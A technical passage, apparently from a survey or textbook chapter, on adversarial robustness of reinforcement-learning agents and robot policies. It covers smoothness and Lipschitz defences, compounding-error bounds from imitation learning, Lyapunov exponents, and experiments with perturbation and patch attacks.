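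The same pattern appeared in Pong. The ordinary network lost to nearly invisible perturbations. With a Lipschitz limit of 10, the agent lost to random noise only when there was so much that a person would have struggled to play too. To succeed, an ℓ₂ attack on this agent had to misrepresent the game in ways that people could recognise, such as partly hiding the puck and making the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place.

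The method of limiting the constant matters a lot. The simplest method, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can amplify its input and multiplies those limits together, which can greatly overstate the sensitivity of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, while the next layer does the reverse. Each can amplify an input by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A network that has to keep the product low may therefore end up much smoother than intended. In Pong, agents with spectral normalisation never learned to win when the limit was 20 or less. A more flexible design, the Sandwich layer, gave much better results.

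Nie and colleagues also limited the Lipschitz constant through the network's design, but for agents with discrete actions. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of size ε can change each of their network's action scores by at most ε, so the chosen action stays the same as long as ε is less than half the gap between the top two scores. If the gap is 0.1, no perturbation smaller than 0.05 (nearly 13/255) can change the action.

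Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and record which action it takes in each state. They then train the smooth network to copy those actions with a large gap between scores. The scores aren't action values, so they can be far apart even when two actions are almost equally good. Nie and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods, especially under large perturbations.

### How much return smoothing recovers

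To estimate how much of an attack's damage came from excessive sensitivity, we can calculate the share of the lost score that smoothing restores:

recovered share = (attacked score with smoothing − attacked score without) / (unattacked score without − attacked score without)

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the share with convex relaxation is 100% for Pong, 94% for BankHeist and 88% for Freeway. For the PPO robots with the noisy search, it is 28% for Hopper, 42% for Walker2d and 118% for Humanoid. Humanoid's figure exceeds 100% because the smoothed agent also walked better without an attack. Under attack, it kept 92% of its own unattacked score.

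The penalty very likely caused most of the improvement, because the task, the basic training algorithm and the attack budget were the same with and without it. There is also some direct evidence that the policies became smoother. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy with continuous actions. On all five tasks they tried, the calculated limit on how far a perturbation could move the action was a few times lower for the agents trained with the penalty than for the other agents.

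But the penalty may have changed more than smoothness. A Hopper agent trained with it might also have learned a steadier way of moving, which would help it recover from wrong actions. The experiments don't separate these two effects. A further experiment could do so by making the smoothed and ordinary agents take equally wrong actions and comparing how well they recover.

The attacks may also have missed some weaknesses. None of the five attacks on the PPO robots trained an attacker to choose perturbations over the whole episode. When Zhang and colleagues trained such an attacker in 2021, an undefended Hopper agent with the same unattacked score fell to 636, somewhat below the 734 in the table. The smoothed agents' scores under attack could be too high for the same reason.

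Smoothness penalties have brought smaller gains on a large robot model. In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model in the LIBERO simulations and penalised the gradient of its action probabilities with respect to the observation. They then shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly covered the camera images. The robot succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 80.8% for a similar fine-tuning method without the penalty. The largest gain, 3.6 points, was on rotated images.

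The gain may have been so small because a gradient describes the response to very small changes, whereas shifting an image can change thousands of pixels by large amounts. The method also penalised large changes in the policy between training updates, so smoothness may not account for all of the 1.7 points. The researchers didn't search for the most harmful image changes, so the result doesn't show how well the penalty would work against an attacker.

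### Where the remaining sensitivity lies

A policy can become less sensitive to the perturbations used in training and more sensitive to others. Korkmaz investigated this by comparing ordinary Atari agents with agents trained using the 2020 smoothness penalty, which Korkmaz classes as adversarial training. For each agent, Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that changed its action, keeping every pixel change below 1/255.

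A Fourier transform splits such a perturbation into patterns of different spatial frequencies, from high ones, where brightness varies from one pixel to the next, to low ones, where it varies gradually across the screen. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that worked on the smoothed agents were more concentrated in the low frequencies. Training had reduced the agents' sensitivity to high-frequency patterns more than to low-frequency ones. Korkmaz suggests that these agents may be more vulnerable to low-frequency changes, though the experiment measured the frequencies of the smallest successful perturbation, not how much return agents lose to low-frequency changes.

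Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much value the agent lost by acting on the altered frame. In Pong, the ordinary agent's losses were spread as widely as if about 2,500 of the 7,056 pixels mattered equally, compared with about four for the smoothed agent. This measure doesn't reflect how large the losses were. In BankHeist, both agents were vulnerable to changes near the fuel gauge, which makes some sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

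Korkmaz concludes that an attacker can overcome the certified defence within its certified budget. No perturbation within that budget can change an action that has a valid certificate, so the attacks may have worked because many actions had none. Zhang and colleagues could certify every action in their Pong and Freeway tests, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They couldn't certify any actions with the PGD version of the penalty.

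An action without a certificate may still be hard to change, and changing it may have little effect on the score. The RoadRunner agent scored about 44,700 under attack and 44,600 without it, even though more than half its actions had no certificate. Its total score is hard to certify because there are so many possible outcomes. If an attacker could choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there could be over a million paths to check.

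### Defended policies and defended classifiers

Under attack at ε = 1/255, the best smoothed agents kept their full score in Pong and 99.8% of their unattacked score in BankHeist. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 classifier labeled 46% of images correctly, but the attack's budget was 8/255, eight times as large. By 2024, the best classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, had passed 70% at that budget. These figures don't show that either kind of network is easier to defend.

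The difference in budgets suggests that researchers have tested policies less severely than classifiers. Nie and colleagues note that earlier defended agents had trouble in video games once ε exceeded 5/255. An Atari agent's screens are much less varied than the photographs in CIFAR-10. The robots' budgets of 0.05 and 0.075 apply to normalised sensor readings, so they have no pixel equivalent, and the 2025 LIBERO tests had no ε. A fair comparison would test defended policies and classifiers with similar inputs at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

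There is better evidence about which methods work. The defences that did better than adversarial training made the agent's problem more like classification. The DQN penalty treats the agent's preferred action as a correct label, and Nie and colleagues' network learns from another agent's recorded choices. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used a similar method against a different threat, in which someone rearranges the objects in a simulated kitchen before the agent starts cooking. They first trained the agent to act much as it had in the original kitchen, so that it would earn some reward in the altered one, and then trained it on rewards.

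Training an agent to copy another can leave it playing poorly. An earlier defence of this kind, which Zhang and colleagues included in their comparison, scored 18.1 in Pong under a four-step attack, close to its unattacked 19.7. In BankHeist, the same method lost little to the attack because it had never learned to play well, scoring only 239 without any attack, compared with 1,308 for ordinary DQN.

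Policies are harder to defend than classifiers if we borrow the classifier's training method, but much less so if we use one suited to reinforcement learning. Most of the difficulty seems to come from learning the task while under attack.

### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations. Their proof uses the three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack. In state 1, action 2 earns a point and moves the agent to another state. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns a point and keeps the agent where it is. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

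With γ = 0.99, the values under the strongest attack are:

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

To match the 100 points from states 2 and 3, a policy must take action 1 whatever it observes. If it ever took action 2 on seeing state 1, the adversary could always show it state 1. But a policy that always takes action 1 earns nothing from state 1, where a random policy earns 50, so no policy that uses only the current observation can be best from all three states.

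This makes it harder to say what a defence should aim for, but it doesn't mean every defence must perform badly. A designer who knows how often each starting state will occur can still sensibly aim for the policy with the best average performance.

Memory can help here, as it did in the grid with traps. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, argue that smoothness penalties protect too little against strong attacks and are also overly cautious, because they don't use information from earlier observations. Suppose an agent sees its position as 5 and knows that the error is at most 1, so its true position is between 4 and 6. After it moves one unit to the right, it must be between 5 and 7. If it now sees 7.5, it must also be between 6.5 and 8.5, which leaves only positions between 6.5 and 7. Both observations were wrong, but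 together they reduced the range from 2 units to 0.5.

Sun and Zheng's agent considers every state that is still possible and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. It uses a recurrent network to estimate the possible states in large tasks, and an image-generating model to clean up the screen in Atari. Sun and Zheng report much better results than earlier defences under strong attacks and similar results under weak ones.

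### What smoothing costs

In these measurements, smoothing mostly lowers performance without an attack by much less than it raises performance under attack. In BankHeist, convex relaxation lowered the unattacked score by 73 points and raised the attacked score by 1,176. In Freeway, it lowered the unattacked score of 34 by 4 points and raised the attacked score by 30. Barbara and colleagues' smoother pendulum policy lost 4 points of reward without an attack. The three PPO robots scored higher without an attack when trained with the noisy search, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged the network from reacting to irrelevant details. Results for these robots vary a lot between training runs, but Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at least 15 times per environment and found a consistent improvement for Humanoid.

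These results come from moderate smoothing. In some tasks the best action changes abruptly, and a policy that is too smooth can't represent those changes. Barbara and colleagues give this explanation for the poor performance of the pendulum policies with a Lipschitz limit of 3, since the best policy switches suddenly between pushing one way and the other.

A robot driving towards a pillar should steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if slightly right. Suppose steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the robot needs to steer by at least 0.5 in either direction to get past. If steering changes continuously with position, it must pass through zero somewhere, and there the robot drives straight at the pillar. With a Lipschitz constant of 4 per metre, the range of positions where it steers too weakly is at least 25 centimetres wide. With a constant of 40, the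 range could be as narrow as 2.5 centimetres, but a small error in the observed position could then change the steering much more.

The same reasoning limits guarantees for discrete actions. If the robot's position can vary continuously, and the policy goes left in some positions and right in others, the scores for the two actions must be equal somewhere in between. Such a policy can't meet Nie and colleagues' ideal of a gap of at least 2ε between the top two scores in every state. Near the point where the scores are equal, even a tiny perturbation can change the action.

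A stochastic policy can be smooth and still steer decisively. Its probability of going left could fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the robot's position changes, even though every turn is a full left or right. This works if the robot chooses once and sticks to its choice, but if it chooses again at every step, it may keep alternating until it hits the pillar.

A robot that switches sharply between steering left and right around an obstacle can still get past if an attacker changes only its first choice, because either side is safe. The attacker can do much more harm by changing the choice repeatedly, so that the robot alternates between left and right, hardly turns, and crashes. Smoothing the steering doesn't prevent this, because a smooth policy already steers weakly near the centre. Remembering which side it chose would help the robot more.

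## How errors grow or die out over an episode

A classifier that mislabels 1% of images will make about 10 mistakes on 1,000 images and about 20 on 2,000, because a mistake on one image doesn't alter the next. An agent's mistake changes the situation it faces next. A robot that steers the wrong way makes its next decision from a different place, where it might steer back or might be more likely to go wrong again.

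### Linear and quadratic growth

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how quickly such mistakes can add up in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations. Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in the states the expert visits, the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε.

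Until its first mistake, the learner is exactly where the expert would be, so the chance that it makes any mistake in T steps is at most εT. After a mistake, it may be in states that never came up in the demonstrations. In the worst case it does everything wrong from then on, which costs at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

εT × T = εT²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a more detailed version of the argument. If errors are independent, the first one occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and an agent that never recovers then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. When εT is small, the average loss is about εT²/2.

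Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a network predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, but at test time the network has to use its own last answer. If a wrong answer makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel the first, the expected number of mistakes is

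T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 items, this comes to about 475 mistakes instead of ten.

Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only linearly with T. It requires ε to be the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, not the expert's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. By much the same steps as in the performance difference lemma,

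extra cost ≤ uεT

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small however long the episode is. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can keep consulting the expert.

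### Using these bounds for perturbations

Both bounds concern mistakes in learning, but we can apply them to perturbations by treating the unattacked policy as the expert and the same policy under attack as the learner. The error rate ε is then the flip rate.

The quadratic bound holds if the experimenter measures the flip rate in states from unattacked episodes, using the same attack, and if there is a limit on how much reward the agent can lose per step. The linear bound needs the flip rate in the states the agent reaches under attack, which may be higher. It also needs the unattacked policy to be able to recover from any single flipped action in those states. (The 2020 bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues contains 1/(1 − γ)² for a similar reason: with discounting, 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of T.)

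The quadratic bound is uninformative once εT exceeds 1. With a 1% flip rate and 1,000 steps, εT² is 10,000, ten times the most the agent could lose. We have to know what a flip does in the particular task to learn anything at such flip rates.

### A 1% flip rate over 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent's action flips at 1% of steps, or about ten times in a 1,000-step episode. If each flip wastes one step and does no other harm, the agent loses ten steps on average. Similarly, a classifier whose labels flip from right to wrong on 1% of 1,000 images gets about ten more wrong.

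If flips are independent and any flip is fatal, the agent survives the episode with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. On average it completes 99 steps and loses the other 901.

If the agent needs five steps to correct each flip, counting the flipped step itself, it loses about 49 steps, slightly less than 5 × 10 because some corrections overlap.

The quadratic growth doesn't show in the fatal case because the agent has already lost nearly everything, but it is clear at a flip rate of 0.01%. The agent then loses an average of 48 steps to fatal flips in a 1,000-step episode and 187 in a 2,000-step episode, almost four times as many. If the agent can recover, doubling the episode length only doubles the loss.

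The survival figure of 0.00004 depends heavily on the flips being independent. If they came in bursts of ten, there would be about one burst per episode on average, and about 37% of episodes would have none. However, bursts would be worse for an agent that can correct one flip but not ten in a row.

Many tasks lie between these cases because a wrong action is fatal only at certain moments. If there are ten such moments in 1,000 steps, an agent whose actions are randomly flipped 1% of the time survives about 90% of episodes. An attacker who can choose when to flip an action can end an episode with one flip at any of those moments.

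### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's ε counts any departure from the expert's action as an error. This makes sense for a choice between buttons, but if the action is a steering angle, the learner will almost never reproduce it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner with n samples can predict a continuous action to within about 1/n but has zero chance of matching it exactly. The error rate ε is then 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless, but the agent may still do well if its individual errors stay tiny.

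Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they may not, even in systems that seem forgiving. Their systems satisfy a strong stability condition. Take two copies of a system that start in states x₁ and x₁′ and receive the inputs u_k and u_k′ at each step k. The system is stable in their sense if, for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ_k Cρ^(t−k)‖u_k − u_k′‖

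where the sum runs over all the steps up to t. The effect of any past difference fades exponentially. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for instance, an error of 0.01 in every action could never move the state by more than 0.1. The condition holds both when the system receives inputs that ignore its state (open-loop stability) and when the expert controls it.

But a learner's errors can grow beyond 0.01. A deviation in the state changes the policy's next action, and that action can make the deviation larger.

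The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's demonstrations. Consider a small deviation z in a direction that the demonstrations hardly explore, and suppose the learner responds to it with an action of a·z. With one choice of the constants, the deviation at the next step is

(1.5 + a)z in the first system, and (−0.875 + a)z in the second.

The deviation shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a shrinks the deviation in both, and the learner can't tell which system it is in. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, lets the deviation grow by about 19% per step in either system.

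The first system would have settled down if the learner had done nothing. Its stability comes from an interaction between two parts of the state, and the actions the learner copies from the expert cancel that interaction.

In the full theorem, the error during execution can be about 1.05^T times the error on the expert's data, up to a constant factor and a ceiling. This multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem requires that:

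- the learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and doesn't know the system's dynamics;
- its average action depends smoothly on the current state alone;
- any random variation in its actions is the same in every state.

The theorem shows that some stable systems have this problem, not that all of them do. If the learned policy and the real system are stable together, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the error on the expert's data, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, however long the episode lasts. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 4, the multiplier is 60. A smoother policy has a smaller multiplier, but smoothness alone doesn't prevent errors from growing exponentially, since the policies in the theorem are smooth.

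With a finite set of actions, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time, so errors compound at most polynomially in T and can even stop compounding altogether. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that longer tasks need not be harder to imitate in some discrete settings if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy).

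If the system isn't stable without the expert's control, the guarantee is much worse. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable systems in which the error grows as 2^T up to a ceiling for any learning algorithm, including those that return a policy with memory.

None of these theorems involves an attacker, but a perturbed observation can also cause the first small deviation. If the trained policy's responses enlarge deviations, the error will keep growing after the perturbation ends.

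### Acting without looking

Better demonstrations can help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain supervised learning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. A less simple policy can also help. The same researchers tested several policies on the difficult system from their proof. An ordinary network trained to copy the expert had badly compounding errors, and it performed worse in the system as training continued, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, especially when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the system is stable unless something reacts to its state in the wrong way.

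Action chunking means executing several actions from a single observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can stop errors from compounding. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole episode is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the episode length T.

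Suppose a policy doubles the deviation each time it observes the state and acts, while each step it takes without observing shrinks the deviation by 20%. A policy that observes at every step doubles the deviation every time. If it instead observes once per chunk of eight actions, the deviation doubles once and then shrinks seven times, to 2 × 0.8⁷ = 42% of its earlier size. Chunks of five would be enough to shrink the deviation overall. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the policy and the system, so fairly short chunks can work.

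The policy has to execute the whole chunk of actions without using new observations. If it predicts eight actions but executes only the first before predicting again, the guarantee no longer holds. Chunking also requires a system that is stable without feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition when the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm towards them.

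For systems that aren't stable, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's movements in some demonstrations while recording the action the expert intended. The learner then sees how the expert corrects small deviations. The method worked well for simulated running robots.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that chunking works in practice mainly because it helps policies with short memories copy experts with longer ones, and less because it prevents compounding errors. A person may pause before grasping a part, for example, and a policy whose input is only the last two frames has no record of how long it has been pausing.

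Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including furniture assembly and gear insertion, and varied the chunk length, which is the number of actions a policy executes before its next observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate length worked best. With demonstrations from automated experts that used only the information available to the policy, success was highest with one action per chunk and fell as chunks got longer. Adding human-like pauses and repeated movements to the scripted furniture expert restored the advantage of longer chunks.

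They did find signs of compounding errors when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the scripted furniture expert, chunks of four actions worked best. Once there were 200 demonstrations, adding more changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of extra training on corrections, using 40 demonstrations per round that started from the policy's own failures, also had little effect on the best length.

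Policies with a longer memory did not need chunking. In the furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy that saw only two frames executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found that longer chunks greatly improved success in a simulated tool-hanging task, even though the policy observed the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this was because the training set was small, or because the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and keeping only its successes made the data harder to copy. Neither explanation contradicts the theorem, which covers the worst case. But Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that, in ordinary manipulation tasks with enough data, observing more often usually helps a robot correct its errors.

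Neither experiment included an attacker. Against an attacker, chunking would involve a trade-off. A policy that observes only every eighth step gives the attacker an eighth as many chances to perturb its input, but each perturbed observation determines eight actions, and the robot can't correct any of them until the chunk is over.

### Measuring growth with Lyapunov exponents

Physicists measure how quickly small differences grow with the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to trained agents. Take two copies of a system whose initial states, s₀ and ŝ₀, are almost identical, and let s_t and ŝ_t be their states after t steps. The exponent is

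λ₁ = lim_{t→∞} lim_{ŝ₀→s₀} (1/t) ln(|s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

While the difference between the two copies is still small, it changes roughly as e^(λ₁t), so the copies converge if λ₁ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive.

A robot's state has many dimensions, and there is one exponent for each. The sum of the exponents is positive if a small volume of nearby states expands and negative if it contracts. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if λ₁ is positive but the sum is negative. The copies then separate but stay within a limited region, so the robot's later movements are unpredictable but not necessarily extreme.

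They used seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. For each task, they trained three agents with each of three algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan ahead in training. For each agent, they estimated the exponents from 20 initial states over 1,000 steps, starting with differences of 0.0001.

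Without control, λ₁ was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simple tasks, so small differences died out, while Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four standing, walking and running tasks.

For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ₁ averaged 0.161. At that rate, a difference grows by about 17% per step, so one of 0.0001 reaches 1 in about 57 steps. On the cheetah task, λ₁ was only 0.034, and the same growth would take about 270 steps. Young and Pugeault also show that changing a SAC walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after about 50 steps.

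These experiments changed the robot's true state once, at the start, and then let the agent observe everything accurately. They show what might happen after an observation perturbation has caused a slightly wrong action, although they didn't test such perturbations.

Movements can diverge without lowering the reward. Dreamer V3 had its highest exponent, 0.169, on the standing task, where it still scored 973 out of 1,000. Two walkers can have their legs in different positions and both be upright. In the three simple tasks, the rewards of the two copies converged for every algorithm, even Dreamer V3, whose states diverged. The pole kept moving within the region where the reward was high.

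In the four harder tasks, the reward sequences diverged too. They could diverge without changing the total reward, because the same rewards could come at different times, but some agents clearly lost reward. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a single initial change to a SAC walker, some changes led to much lower total rewards than others of almost the same size.

They also trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty for disagreement among three predicted futures that start from the same state. The penalty lowered λ₁ in six of the seven tasks, from 0.169 to 0.065 for standing but only from 0.161 to 0.141 for walking. With random noise in every observation, the penalised agents did better in four of six tasks and about equally well in the other two. This improvement suggests that sensitivity to the state contributes to the harm from noisy observations. But λ₁ rose slightly in the pole-swinging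 task, so sensitivity can't be the whole explanation.

The exponent λ₁ describes how very small differences grow or shrink, so a negative value doesn't guarantee that an agent will recover from a flipped action. Behzadan and Hsu found that an agent can correct a tiny tilt of the pole and still be unable to keep it from falling after several wrong pushes.

### Isolated and well-timed attacks in Pong

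Kos and Song tested how often an attacker has to interfere. They attacked their Pong agent with FGSM at ε = 0.001 and compared three schedules with an attack on every frame:

| Schedule | Perturbed frames per episode | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A new perturbation on every tenth frame, none in between | About 125 | Little |
| A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused on the next nine | All | As much as attacking every frame afresh |
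| A perturbation only when the agent's estimate of future reward exceeds 1.4 | About 120 | Large |

The first schedule is good evidence that the agent can recover. After each perturbed frame, it had nine clean frames to move the paddle back, which usually seems to have been enough. The second schedule shows that the attacker can reuse a perturbation, as long as the perturbation keeps acting on the agent.

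The third schedule perturbed about as many frames as the first and did far more harm. Kos and Song chose the threshold to catch moments when the agent was close to winning a point. They conclude that timing matters, which is probably right, but the two schedules also differ in how the perturbations are grouped. The agent's estimate of future reward tends to stay high for several frames in a row, so the timed attack probably perturbed consecutive frames and left the agent no time to correct itself.

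Kos and Song could have separated the two explanations with a fourth schedule that used runs of perturbations of the same length at random moments. If it did as much harm as the timed attack, the grouping would be responsible. They also didn't report how often each schedule changed the agent's action, so the timed perturbations may have changed it more often.

### What decides between growth and recovery

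A flipped action does little harm if the agent can undo it in time. In Pong, the paddle has time to move back while the ball is far away, but not when the ball is about to reach it. Whether the agent has enough steps left to correct the error matters more than how many steps the correction takes.

It also matters whether deviations shrink by themselves. If they do, an agent can recover even if it ignores them, as agents taking random actions did in Simchowitz and colleagues' system. If they grow by themselves, as when a pole starts to fall, the agent has to respond correctly and in time. The policy's responses can also make deviations shrink or grow. Compared with no control, SAC and TD3 made the simple control tasks more stable and the walking tasks less stable.

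The simulator runs that measure action gaps can also test for recovery. The experimenter starts two runs from the same saved state, forces a single wrong action in one, then lets the unattacked policy continue in both. If the difference in total reward soon stops growing, the agent has recovered, and the difference is the reward lost to that action. The largest such loss over many states and wrong actions estimates u in the linear bound. Recording the distance between the two runs' states would also show whether the agent returned to its old path or found another that was just as good.

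To measure how losses grow over time, the experimenter can flip actions at a fixed, low rate and vary the length of the episode. The task must be able to continue indefinitely, as walking can, and the expected number of flips per episode should stay well below one, so that the agent doesn't lose nearly everything. If doubling the length doubles the loss, errors are adding up as they would for a classifier with twice as many images to label. If it quadruples the loss, flips are ending the episode or leaving the agent permanently off course. Exponential growth is easier to detect after a single small disturbance, by checking whether the deviation keeps multiplying by about the same factor every ten steps.

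Random flips can miss rare moments when one wrong action is fatal. The experimenter should therefore also compare three conditions with the same total number of flips: isolated flips, runs of flips at random moments, and runs at moments when the simulator shows that a wrong action would be especially harmful. An agent that withstands isolated flips but not runs at random moments needs time to correct itself. If only the runs at these harmful moments do serious damage, the danger lies in a few critical states.

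## What happens in states the agent has not seen

A wrong action can do lasting harm even when a robot could physically recover from it, because its policy may never have learned how. Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to lower its gripper over a mug. A perturbed camera image makes it move left, and the gripper comes down beside the mug. The attack then stops, and the next image is accurate. But no demonstration passed through that position, so training did little to determine what the network does there. If the robot now moves further from the mug, the next state is even less like the demonstrations, and more errors are likely to follow. A classifier doesn't have this problem because its mistakes don't affect which image comes next.

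How well a policy recovers from a mistake probably depends on how it learned. Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so a policy that copies them gets few examples of how to correct one. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, including early in training when it acts poorly, so it has visited many bad states. It may still have had little practice in the states an attacker steers it into.

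### Unusual observations and unusual states

During an attack, the policy may receive an image unlike anything in its training data even though the robot is in an ordinary position. The robot may also be in an unusual position and observe it accurately. When the attack stops, an unusual image disappears with the next clean camera frame, but an unusual position lasts until the robot gets out of it.

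A perturbed observation can look ordinary and still do harm. If a car's GPS reading is wrong, the car observes an ordinary position, but acting on it may take the car somewhere it has never been.

If a policy has memory, a false observation can keep affecting its decisions after the attack ends. In the *ARB4WM* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues attacked agents that carry an internal summary of the past from one step to the next. One attack pushes this summary as far as possible from its clean value, and they note that the resulting error can affect later decisions. They also attacked only the first half of some episodes to test whether the agents would recover, and report that early perturbations were especially harmful. An agent that does not recover may have a corrupted memory, a bad physical position or both. Replacing its memory with one computed from clean images of the same episode would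 help distinguish these causes.

Early attacks can also do more harm simply because the agent has more reward left to lose. Behzadan and Hsu found that their trained CartPole attackers mostly struck in the first few steps, when dropping the pole loses the most points, whether or not the agent is in unfamiliar states.

### Stopping a fault or an attack partway through

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated robot arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task. The camera images were unaltered, so false observations can't explain the failures. Jo and colleagues conclude that the fault had moved the robot too far from the states its policy expects. However, the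 robot had also lost time, which may explain some of the failures, and a locked joint is a physical fault rather than an attack.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an attack on OpenVLA-OFT, using two groups of ten simulated tasks, LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The attacker computed a 50 × 50 pixel patch in advance and pasted it at a fixed place in both camera views, where it covered about 5% of the image. With the patch present throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch of the same size, the rates were 80% and 95%. The attack patch is plainly visible, so these results don't describe perturbations with a small ε.

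These figures combine the effect of seeing the patch with the effect of the states it leads to. To separate them, Wu and colleagues removed the patch partway through and let the same policy continue with clean images. The policy outputs actions in chunks of eight, and each chunk takes 0.4 seconds to execute. They defined the attack's onset as the first of two consecutive chunk boundaries where the patch changed the policy's actions by more than the 95th percentile of the changes caused by a random patch. They saved the simulator's state at the onset and one, two and five chunks later, then resumed from each saved state.

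The simulator's standard snapshots omitted some variables, such as the gripper's current command, so a resumed run could differ from the original even when conditions were unchanged. Wu and colleagues saved the missing variables and kept only states from which a replay reproduced the original run exactly.

They compared the adversarial patch with three other disturbances. The random patch tests whether hiding part of the view is enough to cause the harm. In the other two, the policy received clean images, but the researchers added an error to its actions that was as large, at each chunk boundary, as the error the adversarial patch had caused. In one version the error took a new random direction each time, and in the other it kept one random direction for the whole episode. All the runs had the same number of steps left after the disturbance ended. The table gives the share of episodes in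 which the robot then completed the task:

| Tasks and time since onset | Adversarial patch | Random patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, at onset | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| One chunk later | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Two chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Five chunks later | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |
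| LIBERO-Goal, at onset | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| One chunk later | 93.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
| Two chunks later | 75.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| Five chunks later | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

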